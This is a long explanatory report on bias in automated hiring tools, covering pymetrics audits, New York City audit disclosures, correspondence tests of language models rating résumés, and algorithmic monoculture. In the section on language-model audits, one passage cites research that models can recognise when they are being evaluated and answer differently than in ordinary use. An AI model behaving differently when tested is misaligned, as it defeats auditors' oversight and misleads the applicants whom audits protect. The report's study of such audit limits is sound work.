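In the pymetrics data, only four positions had adverse impact against White applicants, so complete reversals can't be the main explanation. The ratio for Black applicants averaged 0.84 across positions but was 0.90 in the pooled data. Part of that difference arises because the position-level figure compares Black applicants with the most successful group for each position, which was not always White applicants. The rest could arise because Black applicants applied more often to positions with high pass rates, or because the largest positions had smaller gaps. Bommasani and colleagues don't separate these effects.

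### Why earlier checks were reassuring

Pymetrics had good results from two earlier checks. In one, the company's own researchers examined 60 models that had scored about 400,000 applicants for 26 North American employers in 2019 and 2020. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for Black applicants and 0.97 for Hispanic applicants, both compared with White applicants, and 0.98 for women compared with men. Applicants who chose a version adapted for colour-blindness, dyslexia or ADHD passed about as often as everyone else, but this result doesn't cover disabilities for which the platform had no adapted version.

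Bommasani and colleagues describe that analysis as pooling all applications regardless of position, but the company calculated a ratio for each model and then averaged the ratios, giving more weight to models with more minority applicants. An average can also hide low ratios for individual models. The ratios for Black applicants had a standard deviation of 0.10. If they followed a bell curve around 0.93, about 10% would fall below 0.8, or roughly five of the 52 models compared. This rough estimate suggests that the company's results and the later ones are much closer than they first appear. The company emphasised the average, while the later study counted the positions that fell short.

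The other check, which pymetrics paid for, was the audit by Wilson and colleagues in the summer of 2020. It tested whether, before a model went into use, the company's software did what the company claimed. The auditors examined the code for seven completed models and had the data for one of them. They confirmed that the models did not use race or sex as inputs and that the code calculated impact ratios correctly. They also fed in manipulated staff data, as a dishonest employer might, but could not get a biased model past the checks unnoticed.

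The audit found one weak point in the process. The software did not stop a data scientist from uploading a model without running the fairness test. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The auditors also found that people in some groups were more likely to have missing game results, which pymetrics filled in with the median. This could have distorted the fairness test, so they repeated it using other ways of filling the gaps. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

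All these checks used a reference group, typically of more than 10,000 past players, with equal numbers from each racial group. The auditors warned that this group might not represent future applicants. Suppose that a model rewards quick decisions, and that Black and White players in the reference group decide about equally quickly. If a bank then advertises mainly at universities where White students have practised similar games, the model will pass White applicants more often. Pymetrics said that it rechecked models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the auditors did not examine that process.

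Chance can explain little of what Bommasani and colleagues found. It could push a model that only just passed the test below 0.8 later, but an average gap of 29 points is far too large for a narrow miss. More likely causes are differences between the reference group and the applicants, or changes that employers requested. One of the seven models in the audit came from an employer that had asked for extensive changes to the fairness testing, and the auditors said their conclusions did not cover customised versions.

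The audit was therefore accurate about what it tested, but readers could easily take it to mean more. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents it as an example of accountable AI done well. Sarah Bana, a researcher on the later study, had expected pymetrics' algorithms to be "an example of best practice" and was surprised by the results, according to HR Dive. She also said that buyers tend to take an audit at face value.

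### What the records leave open

About 60% of the applicants had no race recorded. Many were probably never asked, since employers decided whether pymetrics could collect this information and the company told its auditors that more than 75% of players completed its demographic survey. The positions in the study therefore come disproportionately from employers who allowed the question, and those employers may pay more attention to discrimination than others do.

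Missing data left some positions with too few recorded applicants to test, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact. They are right about the number of people affected, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than 10.6%, because the untested positions might show it more or less often than the tested ones.

The number of separate faults is also uncertain. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, so a single faulty model could account for several of the 82 positions. That wouldn't change how many applicants were affected, but it would make the problem easier to fix.

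The study applied an American standard and American racial categories to applicants from many countries. London was the most common city among applicants whose location was known. A gap between White and Asian applicants may have different causes in London, Mumbai and New York, and US law would not cover many of these jobs.

Most importantly, the researchers had no measure of how well applicants could do the job, or of whether the games predicted performance. A gap could arise because a model rewarded a way of playing unrelated to the work, or because one position attracted weaker applicants from one group, perhaps after an advertisement reached different kinds of people. The study shows that the gaps existed, but the researchers could not tell whether job requirements justified them or whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap.

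### Published audits of other tools

Pymetrics is one vendor, and its games differ from other assessments. Some information about other automated hiring tools comes from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required certain employers to publish audits of them since July 2023. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024, from 31 organisations. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from a comparison by sex alone, which fits the small differences between men and women in the pymetrics data.

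The 53% figure makes low ratios seem more common than they are, because each audit reports many ratios, including ones for combinations such as Black women and Asian men. Gerchick and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports in which 96% of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. If each audit contained 20 ratios, and each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, 56% of audits would have at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also reflect very small groups.

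Many of the audits could also conceal a serious gap. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, including data on different jobs. The audits that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published of HireVue tools appear to contain results from the same analyses, so a reader of JetBlue's audit can't tell how applicants to JetBlue fared. For tools that give a score, the audits compare how often each group scores above the median, even if an employer uses a much stricter cut-off.

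Of the audit reports, 16% relied on "test data" rather than data from real applicants, and their methods varied widely. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which would produce similar pass rates for every group no matter how biased the tool was.

Missing information about applicants is the most common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To show how much it could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest pass rates a group could have if every applicant with missing information belonged to it:

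lowest rate = known passes ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known passes + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants recorded as Black pass, another 50 applicants have no race recorded, and the most successful group passes at 55%. The reported impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.55 = 0.91. But if the 50 applicants with no recorded race are all Black, the Black pass rate could be as low as 50 ÷ 150, or 33%, if they all fail, and as high as 100 ÷ 150, or 67%, if they all pass. The ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.61 to 1.21.

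On this assumption, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the people with missing information are unlikely to all come from one group. If they instead had the same racial mix as everyone else, 28% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These percentages are limits on what is possible, not estimates of how many tools had adverse impact.

### Language models as scorers

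Employers can now ask a large language model to rate an applicant from a résumé or interview transcript. No study has examined such ratings on the scale of the pymetrics data. Researchers mostly use correspondence experiments, in which they give a model two or more versions of an application that differ only in details such as the name. Any consistent difference in the ratings must come from those details.

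The best-documented example tested models that are now old. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs from a large Texas school district, all of which included both a résumé and recorded interview answers. The researchers made eight versions of each application, covering four racial groups and both sexes. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral then rated the applicants from 1 to 5. Most rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants moderately higher than White ones. The racial differences were smaller in Mistral's models.

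Even a moderate difference in scores matters at a strict cut-off. If scores follow a bell curve, a model rates Black applicants 0.2 standard deviations higher than otherwise identical White applicants, and the cut-off passes 10% of the White applicants, the impact ratio for White applicants is about 0.7.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models, from GPT-3.5 to the leading models of mid-2026, with 24,024 pairs of applications for each. It adapted the method of a well-known field experiment in which researchers sent invented applications to large US companies. Only one model favoured names associated with White people, and it also favoured male names. Models that favoured names associated with Black people tended to favour female names too. Gao and colleagues conclude that the direction of bias reversed from one generation of models to the next.

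*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wilson and Caliskan, which found that language models used to retrieve résumés reproduced many of the race and gender gaps found in earlier hiring software. For example, an earlier tool that Amazon developed for its own recruiting learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's".

The evidence on gender is just as mixed. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test using real résumés from healthcare, finance and construction, in which seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry. Changing what the résumés said made little difference. But the paper also describes research in which ChatGPT reproduced the gendered language of job advertisements when evaluating candidates.

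### Why the audits disagree

The models themselves differ. After a language model learns general patterns from text, its developer trains it further to give answers that people consider acceptable. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that this step removes much overt discrimination but may leave biases that are hard to predict. A developer trying to correct a preference for White men could overcorrect. This would help explain the reversal between model generations, though the experiments measure only the models' ratings and can't establish what caused them.

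Results also depend on the task. A model that retrieves résumés may compare how closely their wording matches a job description, while a model that rates applicants writes an answer to a question. Even similar questions can give different results. If a model slightly prefers one of two identical applicants, scoring them 3.81 and 3.79, an auditor who asks for whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 would see two 4s and report no bias. An auditor who makes the model choose between them would report an extreme bias, because the model would choose the first applicant every time.

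Changing the prompt, the written instructions to the model, may also change the outcome. Gaebler and colleagues found the same pattern with several wordings, including one that told the model to follow anti-discrimination guidelines. The pattern also persisted when they removed the interview transcripts or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. But they ran these checks on only one model, GPT-3.5. By contrast, *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) concludes that "instrument effects", meaning the effects of how an audit is designed, rival demographic bias in size.

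Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, varied the wording of the job advertisement, another part of the input, while testing six models that anyone can download and run. They also removed parts of the input one at a time and found that an explicit label stating the person's race or sex was the main cause of the bias.

That finding makes it hard to compare experiments that use labels with those that use names. A real résumé rarely states that its author is a Black woman, and a name is a weaker signal that the model may miss or interpret differently. Gaebler and colleagues tested for this by asking the models to identify each invented applicant's race and sex, and in most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. Without such a check, a finding of no bias could mean that the model did not link the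 names to the intended groups.

Realistic material also matters because the name may be one of the few things that distinguish two candidates in a short invented résumé, while a real application contains pages of other information. An obviously artificial task may also reveal to a model that it is being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* cites research showing that language models can often recognise when they are being evaluated, so their answers in an audit may differ from those in ordinary use.

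For these reasons, the experiment with real teaching applications deserves more weight than one with short invented profiles, but the 2026 comparison of 14 models is a better guide to recent systems. Neither shows what happens in an employer's own hiring. The researchers built the scoring process themselves because, as far as they knew, the Texas district did not use algorithms to evaluate applicants.

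### What changing the name can't test

A model can ignore names and still pass one group less often. Suppose it gives extra points for unpaid internships, which applicants from wealthier families can more easily afford. If White applicants are wealthier on average, a larger share of them will pass. A correspondence experiment would find no bias, because it changes the name but not the internship.

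Gaebler and colleagues therefore describe such experiments as a conservative way to look for disparate impact. They also calculated impact ratios for the real applicants. When only the highest rating counted as a pass, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White ones. When the second-highest rating also counted, White applicants passed more often. The samples were too small for precise estimates, but the reversal is another reason to measure pass rates at the cut-off an employer will use. Removing names and pronouns from the applications made little difference to these ratios.

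*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compares several language models with a hiring model already in commercial use, testing them on real résumés with personal information removed. With the names gone, any difference in pass rates must come from the rest of the résumé.

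## What happens when many employers screen with the same vendor?

More applicants fail everywhere they apply than would if each employer's decision were independent. In pymetrics' records, about 10% of the people who applied for four positions were recommended for none of them, compared with roughly 3% to 6% expected by chance. The records can't show how much of the excess comes from employers sharing a vendor and how much from real differences between applicants. Researchers disagree about whether shared algorithms make jobseekers as a whole worse off.

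Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture when many employers make decisions with the same or similar algorithms. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. Few employers can build their own hiring software, so many buy it from the same vendors. Bommasani and colleagues cite a report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue in May 2023, as did eight of the ten largest US federal agencies. These employers did not necessarily use the same assessment.

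### How one rejection can become several

In the simplest case, two employers use the same model with the same cut-off, so an applicant whose results fail at one will also fail at the other. At pymetrics, 42 models served more than one employer, and 142 pairs of employers shared at least one model. But very few people applied to two employers that used the same model, so shared models account for little of the systemic rejection in the data.

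Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad day could lead to several rejections, even for people who usually pass. Suppose someone plays well enough to pass on four days out of five. If they apply for four positions and play again on a different day for each, their chance of failing all four is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16%. If they play once and four very similar models use the results, that chance is about 20%.

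Different models can reject the same people if they use the same information. Twelve of the pymetrics games were the same for every position, although each model gave the results its own weights. Two models that reward careful play will tend to reject the same careless players, even if one model is for a bank and the other is for a warehouse.

A moderate similarity between models matters more as a person applies for more positions. In this example, every model rejects half of all applicants and the scores follow bell curves. The table gives the share of applicants who fail everywhere:

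| Positions applied for | Unrelated scores | Scores with a correlation of 0.5 | Identical scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |

Several of the researchers who later studied pymetrics had predicted this kind of effect in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), which proposed that more people would fail everywhere if the systems that judged them shared components.

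### Measuring systemic rejection

To test this prediction, Bommasani and colleagues grouped people by the number of positions they had applied for. In each group, they calculated the share who had failed everywhere:

observed rate = applicants with no recommendations ÷ all applicants in the group

They compared this with the rate they would expect if the decisions were independent. If an applicant's positions have selection rates s₁, s₂ and so on up to sₖ, the expected rate is

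(1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − sₖ)

The researchers averaged this figure over the applicants in each group, since they had applied for different positions. The formula comes from the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of any number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success. If 70%, 50% and 40% of applicants are recommended for three positions, the expected rate of rejection from all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%. The highest possible rate is 30%, because only 30% of applicants are rejected for the first position.

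As a rough comparison, if every position had the average rejection rate of 41.8% and the decisions were independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four. The observed rate was about 10%. For ten positions, the same calculation gives about 0.02%, compared with an observed 4%.

The researchers' own baseline is more accurate because it uses each position's rejection rate, and people who apply many times may choose stricter positions. If those positions rejected half of their applicants, the expected rate for four applications would be 6% instead of 3%. But the observed rate was also significantly higher than the researchers' own baseline, regardless of how many applications people submitted.

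The result for four applications rests on far more people than the one for ten. Of the 3.4 million applicants, 84% applied only once. Another 35,712 applied for exactly four positions, and about 3,600 of them failed all four. Only 522 applied for ten, and about 21 of them (4%) failed all ten.

Some of the excess may come from how people apply. Someone who gets a job usually stops looking, so people with many applications are more likely to have failed earlier ones. Suppose every application has an independent 50% chance of success, only people who fail apply again, and nobody applies more than twice. Half of those with two applications would have failed both, while the baseline would predict 25%. The study also counted positions instead of employers, so someone who applied for several positions at one company may have been screened by the same model each time.

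### Simulating more applications

A simulation avoided both problems. The pymetrics models gave the same score to the same game results, so the company could score people for positions they had never applied for. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Every one of the 939 received recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11%.

However, if that person had applied for ten positions, each using a different model chosen at random, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendation. For someone whom 58% of the models recommended, the chance would have been about 0.02%.

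The researchers also tried a more realistic version, since nobody applies for every job. For each applicant, they started with the models that had actually assessed that person, then added every model that shared an applicant with one of those. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. They then drew models at random from each person's list.

The researchers had to draw 25 models per person before the share of people who failed all of them fell below 0.1%. If the models' decisions had been independent, ten would have been enough. A real applicant might need more than 25 applications, because several positions can use the same model.

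The simulation is the best evidence that pymetrics' models tended to reject the same people, because it doesn't depend on who kept applying. But it used each person's stored game results, so it can't show how much replaying the games would have helped.

### Were the rejected applicants less suitable?

Employers may reject the same people because those people would do the jobs badly. If so, employers that share no software would also tend to agree. Suppose one applicant in ten has a 90% chance of rejection at each position, and everyone else has a 36% chance. The average rejection rate is about 41%, but 8% of those who apply for four positions will be rejected from all of them, as will 3.5% of those who apply for ten. These figures are close to the 10% and 4% in the pymetrics data, although the example has no shared vendor. The baseline ignores differences between applicants, so any lasting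 difference, fair or unfair, can produce an excess of people rejected everywhere.

Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment in which other researchers sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, systemic rejection closely matched the baseline. Among invented applicants with four applications, 28.9% received no callbacks, compared with an expected 33.3%. Among those with 15 applications, the figures were 1.9% and 1.6%. Across the whole data set, the differences were no larger than chance would explain. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be particular to settings where a single provider assesses everyone.

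The comparison can't rule out differences in suitability, though, because the experimenters had made the applications equally appealing. Even employers who agreed perfectly about what makes a good applicant would have had no reason to keep rejecting the same ones. The data sets also differed, since the experiment recorded callbacks for entry-level jobs, while pymetrics assessed applicants for jobs up to director level. Firms rarely received identical résumés, so Bommasani and colleagues had to treat résumés that shared a name and certain other details as one person's. A better comparison would use real applicants assessed by several unconnected employers.

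Suitability may not explain everything. Even the least successful person in the simulation passed 52 models, so pymetrics' own scores don't suggest that anyone was unsuitable for every job. People also don't play equally well every day, so reusing their results spreads some errors. But neither point shows how large the effect of sharing a vendor was. One way to find out would be to have a second vendor assess the same people. If it also rejected them, that would support the suitability explanation, provided the two assessments didn't share flaws.

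### Do shared algorithms lead to worse hiring?

An algorithm that is more accurate than human recruiters can still lead to worse hiring if competitors all use it. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), using a model in which two firms each hire one person. The firms choose in random order, and the second takes its favourite among the remaining candidates. Each firm can rely on its own human evaluator or on a vendor's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both.

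When two firms share a ranking, the second to hire is worse off because it must take the next person on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first firm's choice. With its own evaluator, it would get a second opinion. Suppose there are three candidates, and each pair that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely. If both firms use the same ranking, neither hires the best candidate 14% of the time. If they use separate rankings of equal accuracy, they both miss the best candidate 12% of the time.

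A ranking shared by two firms has to be more accurate than their separate rankings to make up for the lost second opinion. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under certain conditions, each firm will choose the vendor's ranking even though both would do better if neither used it. They compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

The losses in their examples are small. In one example with two firms and three candidates, the combined value of the people hired was about 4% lower when both firms used the algorithm. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 with human evaluators. Under other assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or even helps. The proof shows that a better algorithm can make hiring worse, but not that this happens often.

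*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the theory to many firms. In its model, firms estimate each applicant's ability with some error, and an applicant needs only one sufficiently high estimate to get a job. If the firms make separate estimates, a strong applicant will almost certainly get a high estimate from at least one of them. If they share an estimate, one error can keep a strong applicant from being hired anywhere, and a weaker applicant gets the job instead. But anyone who does well on the shared estimate gets offers from every firm and can choose their favourite.

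This result depends on very large errors being rare and on firms making their errors independently. But human recruiters often make the same mistakes. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) cites research showing that hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents. Replacing such recruiters with a shared algorithm would lose fewer independent opinions than the theory assumes.

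Hedden and Raghavan also note that a shared score could combine many employers' estimates of a candidate. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms hired slightly better people when they all used the average of their estimates than when each relied on its own. An ordinary shared algorithm did worse than either. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that averaging would be practical, since a vendor would have to collect all the information that employers would otherwise have gathered themselves.

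Employers that share an algorithm may also learn less, because if it always selects people with known strengths, nobody finds out how less familiar candidates would have performed. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the best objection to monoculture. They simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, and firms that started with separate information made better choices over time than firms that all started with the same, equally small set of information. Again, the firms chose best when they pooled everything they knew.

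### Is systemic rejection unfair?

If one employer rejects applicants for an arbitrary reason, such as wearing brown shoes, they can easily look elsewhere. If every employer has the same rule, they can't find work. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions become a moral problem when they shut people out of a large share of the available opportunities. The harm remains even when the rule is reasonable, and a small gain in efficiency for employers may not justify that harm.

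*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops this argument using Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a decision that people must get past to reach other opportunities. Its severity depends on its pervasiveness, meaning how many people and opportunities it affects, and its strictness, meaning how firmly it blocks those who fail. Its legitimacy is a separate question of whether there is a good reason for the barrier.

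Jain and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary society where only warriors live well and a single test decides who becomes one. Even if the test is accurate and all children receive the same training, people whose talents lie elsewhere have no way to live well. They conclude that a severe bottleneck needs attention even when it is legitimate. If they are right, a vendor that controlled access to most jobs could not defend itself just by proving that the applicants it rejected were less suitable.

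Pymetrics was a strict bottleneck, because an applicant it did not recommend was unlikely to go any further, but it was much less pervasive. Applicants submitted an average of only 1.24 applications to pymetrics positions in four years, and the data do not include their applications elsewhere. Someone who failed at every pymetrics position may still have found a job quickly, so the 10% and 4% figures don't show how many people were shut out of work.

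Hedden and Raghavan also challenge the idea that monoculture excludes more people from work. If 100 people apply to 90 firms with one post each, and every post gets filled, ten people will have no job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Firms that agree on the best candidate can't all hire that person, so most must hire someone further down the list. Peng and Garg make the same point. The argument is a good answer to the claim that a shared algorithm must increase unemployment, although it assumes the number of jobs stays the same.

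It is a weaker answer to the worry that the same ten people will lose out every time. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm would account for new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking would change. They add that separate algorithms can keep excluding the same person. For example, if one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, the firms will hire A and C. If both rankings then reverse, B will still be left out.

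But pymetrics' models scored people on games, so a new qualification would not have changed the result. Someone who played badly also had to wait nearly 11 months to try again. The same response to monoculture would be more convincing for a vendor that let people retake its assessment and considered what they had learned since.

### Would more vendors help?

Using more vendors would help only if their assessments made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different language models tend to make the same errors. Two vendors that build on different models could therefore reject many of the same people. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) links correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of systemic exclusion in hiring.

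A single vendor could also vary its decisions, because developers can often build several models that are equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Jain and colleagues support adding some randomness to decisions when predictions are uncertain. Suppose a vendor has ten equally accurate models, and each wrongly rejects a different tenth of the suitable applicants. If four employers all use the same model, 10% of suitable applicants will be rejected by all four. If each employer instead picks one of the ten models at random for each applicant, each will still wrongly reject 10%, but only about one suitable applicant in 10,000 will be rejected by all four.

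This would not help someone whose stored results were poor enough to fail all ten models. They would need a chance to retake the assessment.

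## Do automated assessments treat applicants more fairly than human recruiters do?

Results vary with the tool and with the recruiters it would replace, so there is no general answer yet. When an AI and professional recruiters scored the same recorded interviews, the AI gave women and underrepresented minorities higher scores than the recruiters did. On a Danish recruitment platform, however, recruiters chose more women than the software would have. Many applicants also drop out of automated interviews before anyone scores them, and in two experiments slightly more women than men did so.

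Most comparisons of software with recruiters measure efficiency rather than fairness. For example, they measure whether the people chosen pass a later interview or stay in the job.

### How employers treat equal applicants

Correspondence experiments can measure bias in human screening as well as in language models. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, by Kline, Rose and Walters, describes one such experiment, which served earlier as a comparison for pymetrics. The researchers sent more than 83,000 invented applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Most jobs received four pairs of applications, each with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. The researchers set work histories and other details at random, so neither group was better qualified on average.

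Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.92. Earlier experiments had found much larger gaps. BFI's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024), a brief from a University of Chicago economics institute, describes an experiment about 20 years earlier in which white names received 50% more callbacks. Kline and colleagues think very large employers may discriminate less than others. Contact rates in their experiment were also high, which makes a given percentage-point gap proportionally smaller.

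Some firms discriminated much more than others. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms that discriminated against Black applicants, of which about one is expected to be a false positive. They later graded the firms, and BFI reports an average racial gap of 24% in the worst grade and 3% in the best. A 24% gap means an impact ratio of about 0.8. Men and women were equally likely to hear back on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An assessment that treats groups slightly unequally could therefore be fairer than the recruiters at one firm and less fair than those at another.

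The pooled ratio of 0.90 at pymetrics looks very similar to the employers' ratio, but the real applicants at pymetrics may have differed in ways that mattered for the work. The gap in how employers treated the invented applicants is evidence of disparate treatment because those applicants were equally qualified.

The experiment also doesn't show exactly what recruiters do on their own. Some employers required a personality test or another assessment, and the researchers always gave passing answers. Software may have influenced other decisions too. But the gaps varied little with which outside company ran a firm's application website, so Kline and colleagues doubt that screening algorithms explain the differences between firms.

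The gaps were much smaller at firms whose callbacks came from the same few phone numbers, a sign of centralised recruiting. These firms may also differ from the rest in other ways, but the pattern suggests that an employer might reduce discrimination by centralising recruitment, without automating recruiters' decisions.

### Early studies of tests and algorithms

Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, studied a national retailer whose 1,363 stores replaced informal screening with a test over a year. The working-paper version, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), reports no measurable change in minority hiring, even though minority applicants scored lower on the test. Employers had reason to expect minority hiring to fall, because minority applicants tend to score lower on standardised tests. Median time in the job rose by more than 10%, with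 large gains among both minority and other workers.

Introducing a test on which a group scores lower doesn't necessarily reduce that group's hiring if managers' informal judgements already reflected the same difference. Suppose managers hire 50 people from group A and 40 from group B, and 60% of the hires in each group do well. With a test, they might hire the same number from each group but choose different people, 80% of whom do well. Autor and Scarborough think the most plausible explanation is something like this, with neither the test nor the informal screening biased.

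If the managers had been biased against minority applicants, an unbiased test should have increased minority hiring. A test's effect on a group depends on how biased the test is compared with the screening it replaces, so the retailer's result doesn't show what would happen elsewhere.

Managers can also overrule a test. Aka and colleagues cite 2018 research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, which found that managers who did so hired people who left sooner than those the test would have chosen. If the managers had known something useful that the test missed, their hires should have stayed at least as long. They may have cared about other qualities, but the result suggests poor judgement or bias. This is evidence about efficiency, and it doesn't show whether overruling the test harmed any particular group.

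Aka and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Cowgill, in which a machine-learning résumé screener made better selections than human reviewers and gave more interviews to candidates with unconventional backgrounds. The result is encouraging because such software learns from past hiring, so one might expect it to favour the kinds of people an employer already knows.

Li, Raymond and Bergman proposed a way to counter that tendency in *Hiring as Exploration* (2025). Their algorithm gives applicants extra credit when it has little evidence about people like them. In a simplified version, the score for each kind of applicant is

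score = past hiring rate + 2 × standard error

Suppose an employer has interviewed 400 people with a familiar background and hired 30% of them, but only 10 with an unfamiliar background and hired 20%. The standard errors are about 2.3 and 12.6 percentage points, so adding two standard errors to each hiring rate gives scores of 35% and 45%. A conventional algorithm would choose the familiar group, while an algorithm using these scores would choose the unfamiliar group to give the employer more information about it. If 40 more interviews produced the same 20% hiring rate, that group's score would fall to 31% and the algorithm would no longer favor it.

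The researchers simulated how different algorithms would have chosen among past applicants to a large firm. According to Avery and colleagues, the algorithms would have selected people with higher hiring potential than the firm's recruiters did. The exploring algorithm also made the selected group more diverse, while conventional ones chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. But the simulation counted a selection as successful if the firm would hire the person, so the results still depend on its interviewers' judgement.

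### Who drops out of an automated interview

An assessment can change the applicant pool before it produces any scores. To measure this, Avery and colleagues advertised programming, web design and content jobs across the United States for about two months from April 2024. They told the 3,296 applicants that they had passed a first screening, then randomly assigned them to different next steps. A control group of 667 only had to click a link to confirm their interest. Another 94 had to book and attend a live interview on Zoom, and 2,535 had to record answers to the same set of questions.

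The table shows the share who completed each step:

| Applicants | Confirming interest | Live interview | Recorded interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 68% | 40% |
| With a college degree or more | 87% | 67% | 41% |
| With at least eight years' experience | 88% | 77% | 39% |
| In the top quarter for résumé score | 89% | 70% | 40% |

The recorded interview cut the number of people who continued by more than half. Some of that drop is expected, since clicking a link takes much less effort than answering five questions. The live interview is a better comparison, though only 94 people were invited to one. The 95% confidence interval for its 68% runs from about 59% to 77%, still well above 40%.

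Well-qualified people dropped out at about the same rate as everyone else, so the employer lost strong applicants as well as weak ones.

The AI itself put few people off. Invitations to the recorded interview said whether AI or the hiring team would evaluate the answers. Mentioning AI lowered completion by about three percentage points, which could be due to chance, while asking for video instead of audio lowered it by six. Completion ranged from 44% for audio evaluated by humans to about 36% for video evaluated by AI, so every version lost far more people than the live interview did.

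Women's completion rate for the recorded interview was 5.1 percentage points lower than men's. The overall rate was 40%, which implies that about 42% of men and 37% of women finished, an impact ratio of 0.88 before anyone had scored an answer. In the control group, men and women continued at about the same rate. Avery and colleagues found no similar gap by race. The live-interview group was too small to compare men with women, so the experiment doesn't show whether women avoid recorded interviews in particular or any interview at this stage.

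Avery and colleagues investigated why applicants leave by showing 606 people with suitable skills one of the job advertisements, then an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview. People who saw the recorded version guessed that the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live version. They also rated the process less fair (6.6 out of 10, compared with 7.8). People who thought that more applicants had been invited, or that the process was less fair, tended to be less willing to take part. Discomfort with technology did not clearly predict willingness. An employer might therefore keep more applicants by inviting fewer people and telling them so.

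Dropout was even higher in the AI interviews that Aka and colleagues studied, where 75% of those invited never finished. Men were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points less likely than women to drop out. More experienced applicants were slightly more likely to drop out, but age, sex, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation. Some of the 75% had probably lost interest already, but the researchers could not tell how many because they had no comparison group that only had to confirm its interest.

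Aka and colleagues think motivation explains much of the rest. Five months later, 22% of those who had completed the interview listed a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 16% of those who hadn't. Even among people who completed the interview and failed it, the figure was 21%. Those who finished may have been searching harder. But finishing also requires a free half-hour and a quiet room, so someone with a second job or small children may drop out for reasons unrelated to motivation.

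The interview also moved work from the employer to the applicants. The 6,403 people who finished it spent 30 to 40 minutes each, or about 3,700 hours in total, competing for 35 places at the final interview.

### The same interviews, scored by AI and by recruiters

For applicants who finish, the fairest comparison is to have an AI and a person score the same answers. Avery and colleagues did this with 1,019 recorded interviews. The platform's AI scored the transcripts, while four experienced evaluators from a recruitment firm watched or listened to the recordings and used the same scoring guide. The evaluators didn't know that an AI was also scoring the interviews or that they were in an experiment.

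Avery and colleagues put the AI's and the human evaluators' scores on a common scale. On average, the AI scored women 0.19 standard deviations higher than the evaluators did, and men 0.15 lower. It scored underrepresented minorities, mainly Black and Hispanic applicants, 0.21 higher. The evaluators scored White and Asian applicants higher than the AI did.

These differences changed who would have made a shortlist of the top 25%:

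| | Share of all who finished | Share of the recruiters' shortlist | Share of the AI's shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 59% | 63% | 48% |
| Underrepresented minorities | 32% | 30% | 37% |

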